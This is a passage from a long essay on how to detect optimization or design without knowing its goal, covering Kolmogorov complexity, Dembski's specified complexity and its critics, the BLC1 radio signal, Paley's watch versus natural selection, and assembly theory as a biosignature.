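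That answer makes sense for judging how well an agent serves its goals, but it is the wrong standard for detecting an agent. Someone who finds a bag of stolen cash in a ditch can be confident that an agent was involved, because money almost never gets there otherwise, even if the thief would have earned more by working.

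## Recognising a maker whose goal is unknown

Yudkowsky's formula requires a ranking of outcomes, but someone who finds an unfamiliar machine doesn't know what its maker wanted. They can always invent a ranking that makes the object look perfect. Any sequence of 1,000 coin tosses scores 1,000 bits if the goal was to produce exactly that sequence. If a system can vary continuously, each exact state has a baseline probability of zero, so the score for producing exactly that state is infinite.

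An archer can cheat in the same way by shooting at a blank wall and then painting a bull's-eye around the arrow. But an investigator who finds a finished object cannot name the target beforehand, and so needs a way to tell which targets are reasonable to propose afterwards.

### Twenty heads in a row

In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair compares this problem to a puzzle about coins. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,048,576 (2^20) chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, but every other sequence of 20 flips is equally unlikely. The puzzle is why 20 heads make people suspect the coin.

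This is because they already have a rival explanation in mind. A coin that always lands heads would produce this sequence with certainty, so the likelihood ratio in its favour is 2^20 to 1. If 1 coin in 10,000 always lands heads and the rest are fair, the odds after 20 heads are about 105 to 1 that this coin is one of those that always land heads.

Now suppose the tosses give HTTHTHHHTTHTTTHHTHTH. The hypothesis that someone fixed the coin to produce exactly this sequence also has a likelihood ratio of 2^20 to 1, but its prior probability is tiny. Even if 1 coin in 10,000 were fixed to produce some sequence, and all 2^20 sequences were equally likely to be chosen, the prior probability that a coin was fixed to produce this one would be about 1 in 10 billion. Multiplying by 2^20 brings it back to 1 in 10,000. The tosses therefore give no new reason to think that anyone fixed the coin, although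 they do show which sequence a fixed coin would have to produce.

The jumbled sequence would be suspicious if someone had written it down the day before, because that would raise the prior for this sequence. Altair argues that the same reasoning applies to optimizers. Some optimizer might aim at exactly this heap of gravel, but its prior probability is so low that it remains an unlikely explanation even though the heap fits its goal perfectly. The investigator must still judge by intuition which states look special, and Altair wants something more precise.

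### Patterns with short programs

He suggests *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given pattern. A short program can print a million heads. For nearly every jumbled sequence of a million tosses, the shortest program has to contain more or less the whole sequence. The binary digits of pi also look jumbled, but a short program can calculate them, and anyone who noticed that a coin was producing them would stop believing it was fair.

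There are few short programs, so chance rarely produces a sequence that a short program can output. Fewer than 2^(m+1) programs have m bits or less, and each outputs at most one sequence. There are 2^n possible sequences of n tosses, so the fraction that these programs can output is below 2^(m+1−n). For 1,000 tosses and programs of up to 100 bits, that is less than 1 in 2^899.

Altair proposes treating every program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs higher priors. A state with low complexity then has at least one rival explanation with a reasonable prior. He also gives a reason to expect optimizers to have simple targets. If an optimizer contains a representation of its target, that representation must be much shorter than a full description of the system being changed, because the optimizer is only part of that system.

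A simple target doesn't always produce a simple object, however. Suppose someone wants at least 700 heads in 1,000 tosses and gets them. The chance of this with a fair coin is about 1 in 2^123, so the result scores 123 bits. The order of heads and tails may still be a jumble, but only about 2^877 sequences have at least that many heads, so one can identify the sequence by describing the target and then giving an 877-bit number. That number is 123 bits shorter than a list of all the tosses. If describing the target takes 30 bits, the net saving is 93 bits.

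When the baseline treats all sequences as equally likely, a result can be compressed by roughly its optimization power minus the length of the target's description. This solves the problem of the painted bull's-eye. Producing one exact jumble of 1,000 coin tosses counts as 1,000 bits of optimization, but describing that target also takes about 1,000 bits, so the difference is close to zero.

Kolmogorov complexity is difficult to use in practice for two reasons. No program can calculate it for every sequence, so an investigator who finds a short program knows only that the shortest one is no longer. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. For long sequences the difference between two languages hardly matters, but in most languages a program to print 20 heads is longer than 20 bits, so the theory doesn't explain what is special about Altair's example.

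### A salt crystal

In a grain of salt, sodium and chloride ions alternate on a cubic grid. A short program could list the position of every ion in a perfect grain, and ions scattered at random would almost never form one. But nobody has to arrange the ions, because salt crystallises whenever brine evaporates.

Low complexity is therefore good evidence against random scattering as the cause, but not against ordinary chemistry. This is less of a problem for Altair than for someone looking for a maker, because he wants to detect any mechanism that pushes a system towards special states. On a broad definition of optimization, ions settling into a low-energy arrangement might count.

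A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published his early essays, compared a heap of mud with a salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron. The mud takes far more information to describe but is no evidence of a maker, while the crystal would be strong evidence of one because salt naturally grows as cubes. But impurities in the brine can change the shape of the crystals, so an investigator would need to know which shapes they can produce before ruling out a natural origin.

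### Dembski's formula

In his explanatory filter, Dembski infers design once regularity and chance have failed as explanations. He has also developed a rival measure called *specified complexity*. He is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than evolution does. Biologists overwhelmingly reject that view, but one can assess the measure separately.

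The origin-of-life researcher Leslie Orgel introduced the term "specified complexity" in 1973. In *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, Dembski explains Orgel's idea with three strings of 40 letters. One is BOAT repeated ten times, which represents the order of a salt crystal. Another is a random jumble. The last is an English sentence, neither repetitive nor random, which Dembski compares to DNA that codes for a protein.

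The current formula, which Winston Ewert worked out with Dembski and Robert Marks, is:

SC(E) = I(E) − K(E)

I(E) is −log₂ P(E), where P(E) is the probability of the event under a chance hypothesis. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest description that identifies the event. In one of Dembski's examples, ten people are in a room, and any particular list of their birthdays has a probability of 1 in 365^10, so I(E) is 85 bits. An ordinary list also takes about 85 bits to describe, so its specified complexity, I(E) − K(E), is around zero. If all ten were born on 1 January, and saying so takes 30 bits, the specified complexity is 55 bits.

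Adding detail to the description is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability enough to outweigh the extra length. In another example, ten new Chevrolet Malibus drive past in a row, all red. If 1 Malibu in 10 is red, mentioning the colour adds 33 bits to I(E). The word "red" might add 10 bits to the description, so the coincidence becomes 23 bits more striking.

If chance alone is at work, the probabilities of all events that score at least n bits under the formula add up to at most 2^−n. An event with a description of K bits can score that high only if its probability is at most 2^−n × 2^−K. If no description is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^−K over all events is at most 1, by the Kraft inequality, so these limits add up to at most 2^−n. An investigator who fixes the description language in advance can therefore choose the description after seeing the event and still have an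 upper limit on how often chance would score as high.

This is a real answer to the painted bull's-eye, and it is close to Altair's. The formula can also take this form:

SC(E) = log₂ (2^−K(E) / P(E))

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It compares chance with a rival hypothesis that gives each event a probability of 2^−K, so that events with short descriptions are more likely. The rival hypothesis covers anything that produces simple patterns, intelligent or not. In *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, Elsberry and Shallit (2009) similarly conclude that if specified complexity detects anything, it detects the output of simple computational processes, and they point out that chemistry and physics provide many of these.

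### Which chance hypothesis

The score depends heavily on P(E). If every letter is equally likely, all three of Dembski's strings have the same I(E), 188 bits. "BOAT ten times" has a shorter description than the English sentence, so it scores higher, which reverses the distinction Orgel wanted to draw. A salt crystal would also get an enormous score if the chance hypothesis were that its ions were scattered at random. Its score is low only if P(E) accounts for how salt crystallizes.

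Elsberry and Shallit complain that Dembski is inconsistent, sometimes treating all arrangements as equally likely and sometimes using what scientists know about the cause. When critics raised ice crystals, he replied that the properties of water make their shapes a physical necessity. That is correct, but it relies on knowing about water. Under rare conditions snow also forms triangular plates, for which Elsberry and Shallit knew of no detailed explanation. They say that, by Dembski's reasoning, six-sided snowflakes would be natural and triangular ones designed.

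Elsberry and Shallit give other natural examples, including fungi that grow in rings and frozen ground that sorts its stones into circles and polygons. Before anyone could explain these patterns, a method that accepts design whenever no known natural cause fits would have attributed them to a designer. They call this the "Erroneous Design Inference Principle".

A signal's score depends on the assumptions used to calculate it, even when nobody would take the signal for natural. In the film *Contact*, astronomers receive the prime numbers by radio. Dembski discusses a version with 1,000 binary digits, in which runs of ones represent the primes up to 89, with zeros between them and extra ones at the end. Elsberry and Shallit calculate the probability of this sequence under several assumptions. Converted to bits, their results are as follows.

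| Assumption about the source | I(E) |
|---|---|
| Ones and zeros are equally likely | 1,000 bits |
| 97.7% of the digits are ones | 158 bits |
| It sends 24 primes below 100, chosen at random | 111 bits |

They also found that the string printed in Dembski's book leaves out 59, so "the primes up to 89" does not describe it. Adding "except 59" would lengthen the description by only a few bits, so the mistake barely weakens the case for a sender. But it shows how easily a familiar pattern can persuade a reader who hasn't checked the details.

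### Whether design has to predict anything

Some objections are older than the formula. The first edition of Dembski's *The Design Inference* (1998) counted a pattern only if the investigator could describe it using background knowledge. Fitelson and colleagues objected in a review that anyone could meet this condition by listing every possible outcome. Whether that list is short enough to write out depends on the language used, which has no bearing on whether Caputo rigged his ballots.

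They also objected to Dembski's threshold for deciding that an event was too improbable to be chance, which depended on how many events of the same kind had ever occurred. Suppose Jones buys one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery and wins. If it is the only lottery in history, anyone using the method must reject the idea that the draw was fair, merely because Jones won. If there have been a great many lotteries, they must retain chance as the explanation even when there is good reason to suspect that Jones's cousin rigged the draw. Dembski's method leaves out what matters in both cases, which is how plausible cheating is and how well it would explain the result.

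Rejecting chance as a whole category also requires a complete list of the chance processes that might have produced the event. Dembski responds that the mere possibility of an unknown process is no reason to believe in one. This is reasonable if researchers have searched thoroughly for such processes, but much less so if they have barely studied the phenomenon.

Dembski defends his approach as *eliminative*, meaning that it rules out chance without comparing chance with a specific rival. He sees it as extending the methods of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who rejected a hypothesis when the data fell in a sufficiently extreme region. He has also argued that his critics' comparisons depend on specified patterns too, since someone has to pick out the feature worth comparing. But nobody has to pick out a feature of Caputo's ballots, because the exact order of the 41 results gives the same likelihood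 ratio as the total of 40 Democrats.

Dembski's better argument about unknown goals is that an investigator does not need to know the maker's purpose, since Sober himself accepts that archaeologists can recognise a tool without knowing what it was for. But archaeologists still expect toolmakers to have hands, to prefer workable materials and to want edges, points or containers. These general expectations make some features more likely on a tool than on a natural object, which is enough for a likelihood ratio.

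### The second edition

Dembski and Ewert put the formula at the centre of the second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023). Dembski says that a 2005 version deserved its poor reception because it was unclear. The new definition gives specified complexity a single meaning, which answers part of Elsberry and Shallit's criticism, but it includes no rule for choosing the chance hypothesis.

The book compares the faces on Mount Rushmore with the "Mars face", a natural landform that looks like a face. Dembski and Ewert conclude that the specified complexity of the Mars face is too low to justify inferring design. They are right, and the example shows that a short description isn't enough to infer design, since "a face" is a short description of both.

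The evolution blog The Panda's Thumb has been more critical. Its post *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (2026) discusses a paper by the philosopher Joseph Cosgrove and objects that the book's biological descriptions are phrases such as "binds ATP", which are not programs and can't be used to compute the molecule. The formula can still work if E is the whole class of molecules that bind ATP and P(E) is the probability of getting any of them. But "binds ATP" is short only because biochemists have a name for ATP. The score therefore depends partly on what people have chosen to name, which is a problem if the maker may not have been human.

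Something with a short description also need not be useful. The same post imagines a whale whose genes make it grow into the shape of a sequoia. It would have plenty of specified complexity but would not be well adapted. The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski and Ewert dump functional information* (2024) argues that Dembski's earlier work had a connection with *functional information* that the new edition has lost. Functional information measures how rare sequences are that perform some function at least as well as the observed one. This is Yudkowsky's measure with the function as the target, so it is more relevant to optimization than brevity is, but someone has to name the function before it can be calculated.

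### An alien machine

In *Recognizing Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) tries to infer a maker without knowing the object's function. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming machine. Its cables carry large currents and turn out to be flexible, high-temperature superconductors, and its dozens of gears turn together, perfectly meshed. He doesn't know what the machine does, but feels sure that something intelligent built it. He then asks how he can recognise intelligence without knowing its target, if intelligence means hitting a narrow target.

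His answer is that makers with very different goals face some of the same intermediate problems. Many projects need parts that keep their shape, which can be made from hard metal. Generating power in one place and using it in another is often efficient, so many machines need a way to carry force or current. Gears carry force, and most randomly shaped wheels would jam or fly apart. An investigator can see that the gears solve this problem without knowing what the force is for.

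One can write this as a probability. If g stands for a possible goal, then:

P(E | agent) = Σ P(g) × P(E | agent with goal g)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10 plausible goals requires carrying force from one place to another, and that 1 in 100 agents with such a goal would use meshed gears. An agent would build a gear train 1 time in 1,000. If natural processes would produce one less than 1 time in a billion, the likelihood ratio in favour of an agent is more than a million. The investigator has averaged over the possible goals without identifying the right one, and that average is the estimate Fitelson and colleagues found missing from Dembski's filter.

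The average depends on P(g), as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He assumes that the aliens' goals have some regularity, so that they don't want something completely different at each time and place. Someone who saw aliens repeatedly make cheesecake would conclude that they liked cheesecake, and the same expectation of regular goals makes durable parts look useful. If every possible goal were equally likely, however disordered, a cloud of dust would be as good a candidate for a machine as the gears. Altair's preference for short programs has a similar effect, but Yudkowsky's version also requires the parts to be useful, and the regularity of a salt crystal doesn't solve any obvious problem.

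### Recognising only what people build

Readers of the essay objected that Yudkowsky had recognised only a resemblance to human machines. People on Earth know which things they made, and these include gears and cables. One commenter suggested that aliens landing here might see a beach as a machine of unknown purpose, since its grains are durable and often nearly round. Another pointed out that a rubbish heap looks unnatural only to someone who knows a lot about nature on Earth, and that it isn't a machine.

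These objections are partly right. Yudkowsky needs to know what the planet's natural processes produce, just as an archaeologist needs to know how local flint breaks. But his argument does not depend on every machine resembling a human one. Simple wear produces rounded grains, which don't need to fit one another, whereas a gear's teeth must match those of its neighbours in size and spacing. Any maker who used gears to transmit force would face the same constraint.

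A commenter also argued that nobody can call gears well made without guessing their purpose, because some machines, such as bombs, are meant to fly apart. This is true of the machine as a whole, but even a bomb needs parts that hold together until it goes off. Durability is therefore useful for a very wide range of purposes, though not all.

In *Detecting Intelligence*, a 2016 paper comparing intelligent design with the Turing test, Montañez replies that a bias towards human-like makers leads to missed detections, not false alarms. We might miss an alien who built with slime, but anything that resembled human work would still be good evidence of a mind. The first half of this reply is persuasive, though the second isn't, because natural processes can also produce things that resemble human work, as the eolith collectors found. Montañez notes that living things contain gears and springs, and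 treats this as a hint of a mind behind nature. It could equally be the kind of false alarm he says the bias avoids. As one of Yudkowsky's readers remarked, evolution has made gears and electrical conductors, so the alien machine might be evidence of an optimizer without being evidence of intelligence.

In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram questions the distinction altogether. He imagines a spacecraft exchanging signals with a planet covered in storms. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the storms' computations are as sophisticated as those of human brains. He therefore calls the weather an alien intelligence, and says people describe something as technology only when they can connect it to human purposes.

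If the principle is right, nobody could identify a maker by the sophistication of a process alone. But a process can perform sophisticated computation without optimizing anything. A storm, for example, may be as hard to predict as a brain without reliably producing any outcome that ranks high on a simple ordering. Yudkowsky's gears reliably do something much easier to describe.

### Signals that looked artificial

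Radio astronomers faced this problem in 1967, when Jocelyn Bell discovered a source that pulsed every 1.337 seconds. Elsberry and Shallit note that her team tracked it for 30 minutes at least once, which would be about 1,340 pulses. Such a long, regular series has a very short description, and the team named the source LGM-1, for "little green men". Parallax showed that the signal did not come from Earth. The team then found similar sources in other parts of the sky, and it seemed unlikely that several civilizations were sending the same kind of signal. The sources were pulsars, or spinning neutron stars. Elsberry and Shallit stress that the astronomers compared alien transmitters and natural sources as explanations throughout, instead of inferring design once the natural causes they knew of had failed to explain the signal.

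The signal BLC1 was harder to dismiss. On 29 April 2019 the Breakthrough Listen project, which searches for signs of technology beyond Earth, was observing Proxima Centauri with the Parkes radio telescope in Australia when it recorded a signal in a very narrow band of frequencies near 982 megahertz. Known natural sources in space spread their radio energy over a wider band, so this pointed to a transmitter. According to Centauri Dreams' *blc1 the proxima signal and what we learned* (2021), the frequency also drifted by 0.038 hertz per second. A transmitter on a rotating or orbiting planet can produce such a drift, because its speed relative to the telescope keeps changing.

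However, human transmitters also produce narrow signals, and many of them are near any telescope. The narrow band was therefore strong evidence of technology but hardly any evidence of aliens. To distinguish a signal from the star from human interference, the astronomers alternately pointed the telescope at Proxima Centauri and away from it. A signal from the star should disappear when the telescope points elsewhere, while interference from nearby equipment will usually remain.

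Astronomy's *Technosignature from Proxima Centauri* reports that this comparison left 5,160 detections. The team then removed those at the frequencies of known transmitters and those that drifted like satellites, which left one event. It lasted about two and a half hours, and Fourmilab (2021) lists this persistence as another reason the team thought it was unlike the satellites and aircraft they had seen before.

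Passing these tests was weak evidence on its own, because the search began with so many signals. Suppose that intermittent interference is equally likely to be on or off at each pointing. Over ten pointings that alternate between the star and elsewhere, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing every time the telescope faces the star and never when it faces away. Among 100,000 such signals, about 98 would pass by luck. The eolith collectors overlooked this problem when they judged their best flints without allowing for how many they had searched.

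The astronomer Sofia Sheikh therefore looked for similar signals in a larger set of observations from other times, as *Mysterious radio signal from Proxima Centauri was definitely not aliens* describes. She found a family of them at related frequencies, including some that continued when the telescope pointed away from the star. Their spacing suggested *intermodulation*, which happens when signals mix in electronic equipment and produce new frequencies. For example, signals at frequencies f₁ and f₂ can produce another at 2f₁ − f₂. These by-products can fall outside the bands of known transmitters, and they drift if the original signals do. BLC1's appearances had happened to coincide with the telescope's observations of Proxima Centauri.

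Breakthrough Initiatives' *Breakthrough Listen Releases Analysis of Previously Detected Signal* (2021) reported that the signal was probably interference from human technology. Danny Price, one of the astronomers, told the Australian research centre ICRAR that the interference was of a very unusual kind that the team had not seen in its data before. It could not have been on a list of known interference, so eliminating the known causes had left an alien transmitter looking plausible.

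The astronomers were right that BLC1 came from technology, but its makers were people on Earth. They produced the signal unintentionally, just as macaques produce stone flakes when they crack nuts.

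## Telling a designer from natural selection

Natural selection can't explain a chipped flint, but it is an alternative to a designer as the explanation for an eye or a wing, whose parts can fit together as well as a machine's.

### Paley's watch and Hume's objections

The English clergyman William Paley gave the best-known version of the design argument in *Natural Theology* (1802), though the philosophers De Cruz and De Smedt point out that other writers had used the example of a watch before him. Paley credited the watch to a maker because its springs and wheels work together to show the time. He concluded that living things also had a maker, since he thought it absurd that chance had produced them. The course notes *The design argument* quote his claim that "every manifestation of design" in the watch also exists in nature, to a far greater degree.

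David Hume had already attacked such arguments in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, after his death. One of his characters objects that the universe is not much like a house. We know houses have builders because we have seen people build them, but nobody has seen anyone make a world. He adds that the argument could not show whether the designer was a single expert, a committee or a beginner. He also suggests that matter in endless motion might eventually settle into an arrangement that lasts, and that animals whose parts did not suit one another would have died. This comes close to a rival explanation, but Hume did not explain how one good arrangement could build on another.

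Hume treated the design argument as an analogy, which is only as strong as the likeness between a watch and the world. Sober, whom the blog post *demsbkis refutation of humes criticism* (2009) quotes, takes it as an inference to the best explanation instead, and says that Hume's criticisms then "entirely lose their bite". If O is the observation that the parts of an eye work together to form an image, the argument is that:

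P(O | design) > P(O | chance)

How closely an eye resembles a watch doesn't matter here. Hume's point about experience is harder to dismiss, because we use our knowledge of builders to judge how likely a builder is to produce a house.

### What Darwin added

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin supplied the step that Hume's suggestion lacked. Natural selection preserves useful changes, so later changes can build on them.

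Suppose an organ needs 20 features, and each appears by chance in 1 birth in 100. All 20 will appear together in 1 birth in 10^40. But if each feature helps as soon as it appears and its bearers pass it on, each takes about 100 births to appear, and all 20 take about 2,000. Real populations often lose useful variants by accident, which slows the process, but it is still far faster than waiting for all 20 to appear at once.

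Paley's argument against chance may be sound, but it does not address natural selection. Vridar's *The Argument from Design Meets a Third Contender and Bayes* (2014) explains that a creationist now has to show that an adaptation is more probable given a designer than given natural selection. *The Design Argument* (Sober, 2018) describes how creationists instead contend that selection cannot be the right explanation. Even if they were right about some organ, they would still need a probability for that organ given design.

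A design hypothesis gives an observation a probability only when combined with assumptions about the designer's goals and abilities. Sober calls that probability the "Achilles' heel of the design argument", in a passage quoted by the blog Exile from Groggs (2006). Suppose selection would produce a certain kind of eye in 1 lineage in 10. If a designer were certain to want that eye and able to make it, the eye would favour design by 10 to 1. If there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the designer wanted it, the same eye would favour selection by 100 to 1.

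Inferring from the eye alone that its designer must have wanted it would be circular. Archaeologists avoid this circularity because they know about toolmakers from other evidence. Yudkowsky's argument about the alien machine averages over possible goals, but it still depends on some idea of which goals are plausible, which is very hard to judge for a designer with unlimited powers.

Natural selection, too, predicts an eye only with extra assumptions about the ancestor, the available variations and how much good eyesight helped animals survive and reproduce. Biologists can check many of these assumptions independently by breeding animals, comparing living species and studying fossils.

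### Traces of ancestry

Natural selection can only modify what a population already has. A designer could work within the same limits but would not have to. The best evidence for telling them apart is therefore often a feature that reflects an organism's history rather than its needs.

Repeated copying and branching leaves groups within groups. Dogs and wolves belong to a larger group of carnivores, which belongs to the mammals, which belong to the vertebrates. People can arrange almost anything this way, including furniture, so the arrangement proves little. Ancestry makes the stronger prediction that different features should give nearly the same tree. Ten species can branch from a common ancestor in 34,459,425 ways if each split produces two branches. If two genes gave random trees, the trees would match exactly about once in 34 million tries. Trees from different genes often disagree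 in places, so biologists test whether they are much more alike than expected by chance.

A designer might also give similar animals similar genes because they have similar needs. Shared faults are harder to explain by similar needs. Humans and other apes carry a broken copy of a gene that most mammals use to make vitamin C, and their copies have some faults in common. These shared faults suggest a common ancestor, just as the same odd mistake in two pupils' work suggests copying.

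Designers can also copy a feature from one product to another, as carmakers did when they fitted airbags to models with quite separate histories. Separate evolutionary lineages generally don't share features this way. Bats and birds both fly, but no bat has acquired a bird's feathers. Octopuses and humans have similar camera-like eyes, but the nerve fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells in an octopus and in front of them in a human, as expected if the eyes evolved separately. Genes are an exception, since bacteria often exchange them and aphids have acquired some from fungi. The absence of borrowing is therefore good evidence of natural selection for whole organs in animals, but not for single genes in bacteria.

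Planning ahead would be another mark of a designer. A builder digs foundations that are useless until a house stands on them, whereas selection can't favour a change because it will be useful later. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, a new mutation with no effect has a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading to everyone. One that increases the number of surviving offspring by 1% has about a 1 in 50 chance, and one that reduces it by 1% has practically none. A harmless step can therefore spread by luck before it becomes useful, but a series of harmful steps towards a later benefit would be strong evidence against selection.

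Such a run is hard to recognise in a finished organism. Every stone in a finished arch may be necessary, but a wooden frame held the stones up during construction. Similarly, an organ that fails when it loses any one part may once have had other supports, or its parts may have had other uses.

### A nerve that takes a detour

The left recurrent laryngeal nerve carries signals from the brain to muscles of the voice box, in the upper neck. It branches from a larger nerve in the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and runs back up the neck, a detour of several metres in an adult giraffe.

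In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct route from the brain to the gills, passing behind one of the arteries that serve them. In their descendants, some of these arteries became the large vessels of the chest. As necks lengthened and the heart moved further from the head, the nerve stayed hooked behind its artery, so it had to grow longer. Each small increase in length did little harm, but moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required a sudden change in how the embryo develops.

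The nerve can take a direct route. In fewer than 1 person in 100, the artery that normally holds the right-hand nerve down develops differently, so that nerve runs straight to the voice box. These people can speak normally.

If mammals descend from fish, the detour of the recurrent laryngeal nerve is close to what one would expect. The detour would be very improbable under a designer who always took the shortest route, but likely under one who adapted an existing fish. If we guess that 1 in 10 plausible designers would have kept the old route, the likelihood ratio is about 10 in favour of descent, but this figure depends on the guess. Critics who say that no competent designer would have built such a nerve are also assuming that they know what the designer wanted.

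Some defenders of design explain the detour by pointing to the branches the nerve sends to the windpipe and gullet on its way up. This is a weak reason, because the larger nerve passes close to both and already supplies parts of them. Finding the same detour in hundreds of mammals doesn't provide hundreds of independent pieces of evidence, since they probably all inherited it from one ancestor.

### Engineers also keep old parts

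An old part in an awkward place doesn't prove that nobody designed the whole, because designers also keep old parts when they change a design. Boeing designed its 737 airliner in the 1960s to sit close to the ground, which made it easier to load. When later versions needed bigger engines, the engineers kept the low body and flattened the undersides of the engine casings to fit. Programmers likewise leave old code in place because replacing it might break something else.

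But the 737 also acquired instruments and engine technology developed for other aircraft, and Boeing could abandon its old plans and start again, as it did with the 787. An investigator comparing many airliners would find parts shared between separate families. In animals, awkward old parts occur together with consistent family trees and little borrowing of organs between lineages, and this combination favours descent.

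Traces of ancestry do not exclude every kind of designer. Dog breeders choose which animals reproduce, and their dogs keep all the traces of ancestry that wolves have. The evidence for a breeder is who benefits from the changes. Darwin wrote that a structure formed for the exclusive good of another species would destroy his theory, since natural selection could not produce it. A seedless banana comes close to being such a structure, because it suits the people who eat it and the plant depends on growers to propagate it.

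### Assembly theory

These comparisons all require relatives of the thing being studied. A probe that detects a strange molecule on another world may have no relatives to compare it with, and nobody will know what the molecule is for. The chemist Leroy Cronin, the astrobiologist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed assembly theory to try to detect selection without knowing its target.

The theory uses two quantities. The *assembly index* is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, when anything already built can be used again. The *copy number* is how many identical examples there are. Bieniawski (2026), in *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem*, gives two strings of eight digits with different indices. The string 01010101 takes three steps:

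1. 0 + 1 → 01
2. 01 + 01 → 0101
3. 0101 + 0101 → 01010101

The string 00011101 also has four zeros and four ones, but it takes six steps to build, because 01 is the only piece that can be built once and used twice.

A high index alone means little. A heap of gravel would take a great many steps to assemble, but nobody expects to find a second heap exactly like it. Many identical copies of a complicated object need an explanation even if nobody can say what it does. This avoids the painted bull's-eye, because copying takes the place of the target. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, combine the two quantities in a single score for a collection of objects:

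A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is its copy number and N is the total number of objects. A kind with only one copy adds nothing. Raising the index from 15 to 20 multiplies a kind's contribution by about 148, whereas doubling a large number of copies roughly doubles it.

Kempes and colleagues use "selection" for anything that leads to some objects forming instead of others, from differences in reaction rates to genetics. A high score would therefore not show that Darwinian evolution had occurred. The more specific claim is that lifeless chemistry can't make large numbers of objects with a high index.

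### The 2021 experiment

Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, tested this claim on molecules, taking chemical bonds as the basic parts. They first modelled molecules forming at random. A molecule with an index between 15 and 20, depending on the model's assumptions, had about a 1 in 10^23 chance of forming, which would make it far too rare for any instrument to detect.

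They then measured real molecules with a tandem mass spectrometer, which sorts charged molecules by mass, breaks up selected ones and records the fragments. A molecule made of repeated pieces tends to give fewer kinds of fragment. In more than 100 known molecules, the number of fragment peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the calculated index, so the team could estimate the index of an unknown molecule without working out its structure.

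The samples came from several kinds of source:

- living things and their products, including *E. coli* bacteria, yeast, seawater, beer, whisky and the drug Taxol
- laboratory chemistry without enzymes, including the Miller–Urey experiment, which passes sparks through simple gases
- minerals such as quartz, limestone and granite
- coal and burnt yeast
- samples whose identity the team did not know during the analysis, including the Murchison meteorite, bay sediment and biological material about 14 million years old

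Only samples from living things gave an index above about 15. Some samples from living things, including the bay sediment and some of the whisky, did not exceed that level, so a low reading does not rule out life.

The absence of false alarms is encouraging but, as with Peacock's 50 natural flints, it does not show how rare they are. The random model can't show this either, because real chemical reactions do not form bonds at random. A reaction that strongly favours one product may make a complicated molecule much more often than the model predicts.

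### Whether the index is just compression

Reusing pieces that have already been built is similar to how a compression program replaces repeated text with a short code. *Formalising the Pathways to Life Using Assembly Spaces*, an earlier paper on assembly theory, noted that the theory could be used to define a compression algorithm. The paper also proposed using assembly to tell a pulsar's signal from birdsong.

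*Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that the assembly index only approximates Kolmogorov complexity, by a method similar to Lempel–Ziv compression. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues, 2024) argues that the index reduces to Shannon entropy, which for a string depends on how often each symbol occurs. That paper and *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024) also report that ordinary compression measures correlate with the mass-spectrometry data.

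Kempes and colleagues answered with counterexamples. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters in the same numbers and so have the same entropy, but their indices are 4 and 5. A string of 1,024 identical letters takes ten joining steps, while the Lempel–Ziv–Welch program outputs 45 codes for it. Across 10,000 rearrangements of one 16-letter string, the index and that program's output had a correlation of only 0.25. They attributed much of the agreement critics had found to size, since longer strings and bigger molecules tend to score higher on every measure.

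These examples refute the claim that the index is exactly equivalent to entropy or to that program. However, it is equivalent to another kind of compression. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) shows that a string's index equals the size of its smallest grammar, the shortest set of rules of a certain kind that generates the string. Computing the index is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case. Bieniawski tested eight practical compression algorithms as estimates. On the most complex binary strings, their average errors ranged from 4% to about 20%. The best algorithm also ranked strings of equal length well, with a correlation of at least 0.916 for binary strings of 30 digits.

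Kempes and colleagues had allowed for such an equivalence and said that it would not invalidate the theory. They are right, because a measure can be useful without being mathematically new. To be useful for detecting life, the index must separate living from lifeless samples better than measures that are easier to compute. Kempes and colleagues expect it to make fewer errors because it has a physical basis, but this prediction needs to be tested by a direct comparison on new samples.

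They also explain why they do not measure Kolmogorov complexity. A polymer whose units spelled out the first 100 digits of the number *e* would have a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can calculate the digits. But a lifeless pond cannot run that program, so the polymer would be about as hard to form there as a random one of the same length. This is a good reason to count joining steps instead when the alternative is undirected chemistry.

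### Minerals above the threshold

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for complicated structures that form without life. They studied *heteropolyanions*, charged clusters of oxygen and other elements that can assemble in water before a crystal forms. Most had low assembly indices because they are symmetrical. One cluster in tourmaline has more than 100 bonds but can be assembled in 11 steps.

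The clusters in two rare minerals, ewingite and ilmajokite, scored 20 and 21 by the method used in 2021. A more exact method gave 18 for each. That method usually lowers the indices of organic molecules too, so Hazen and colleagues thought the threshold might fall to 13 or 14. The clusters exceed the threshold under both methods.

The theory's developers replied in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* (Walker, Mathis and colleagues, 2024) that the threshold of 15 was an experimental result for organic molecules held together by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Hazen had calculated his indices from crystal structures instead of measuring them. Walker and colleagues doubted that anyone could count identical clusters in solution, where the clusters form many different combinations, and expected minerals to have a different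 threshold.

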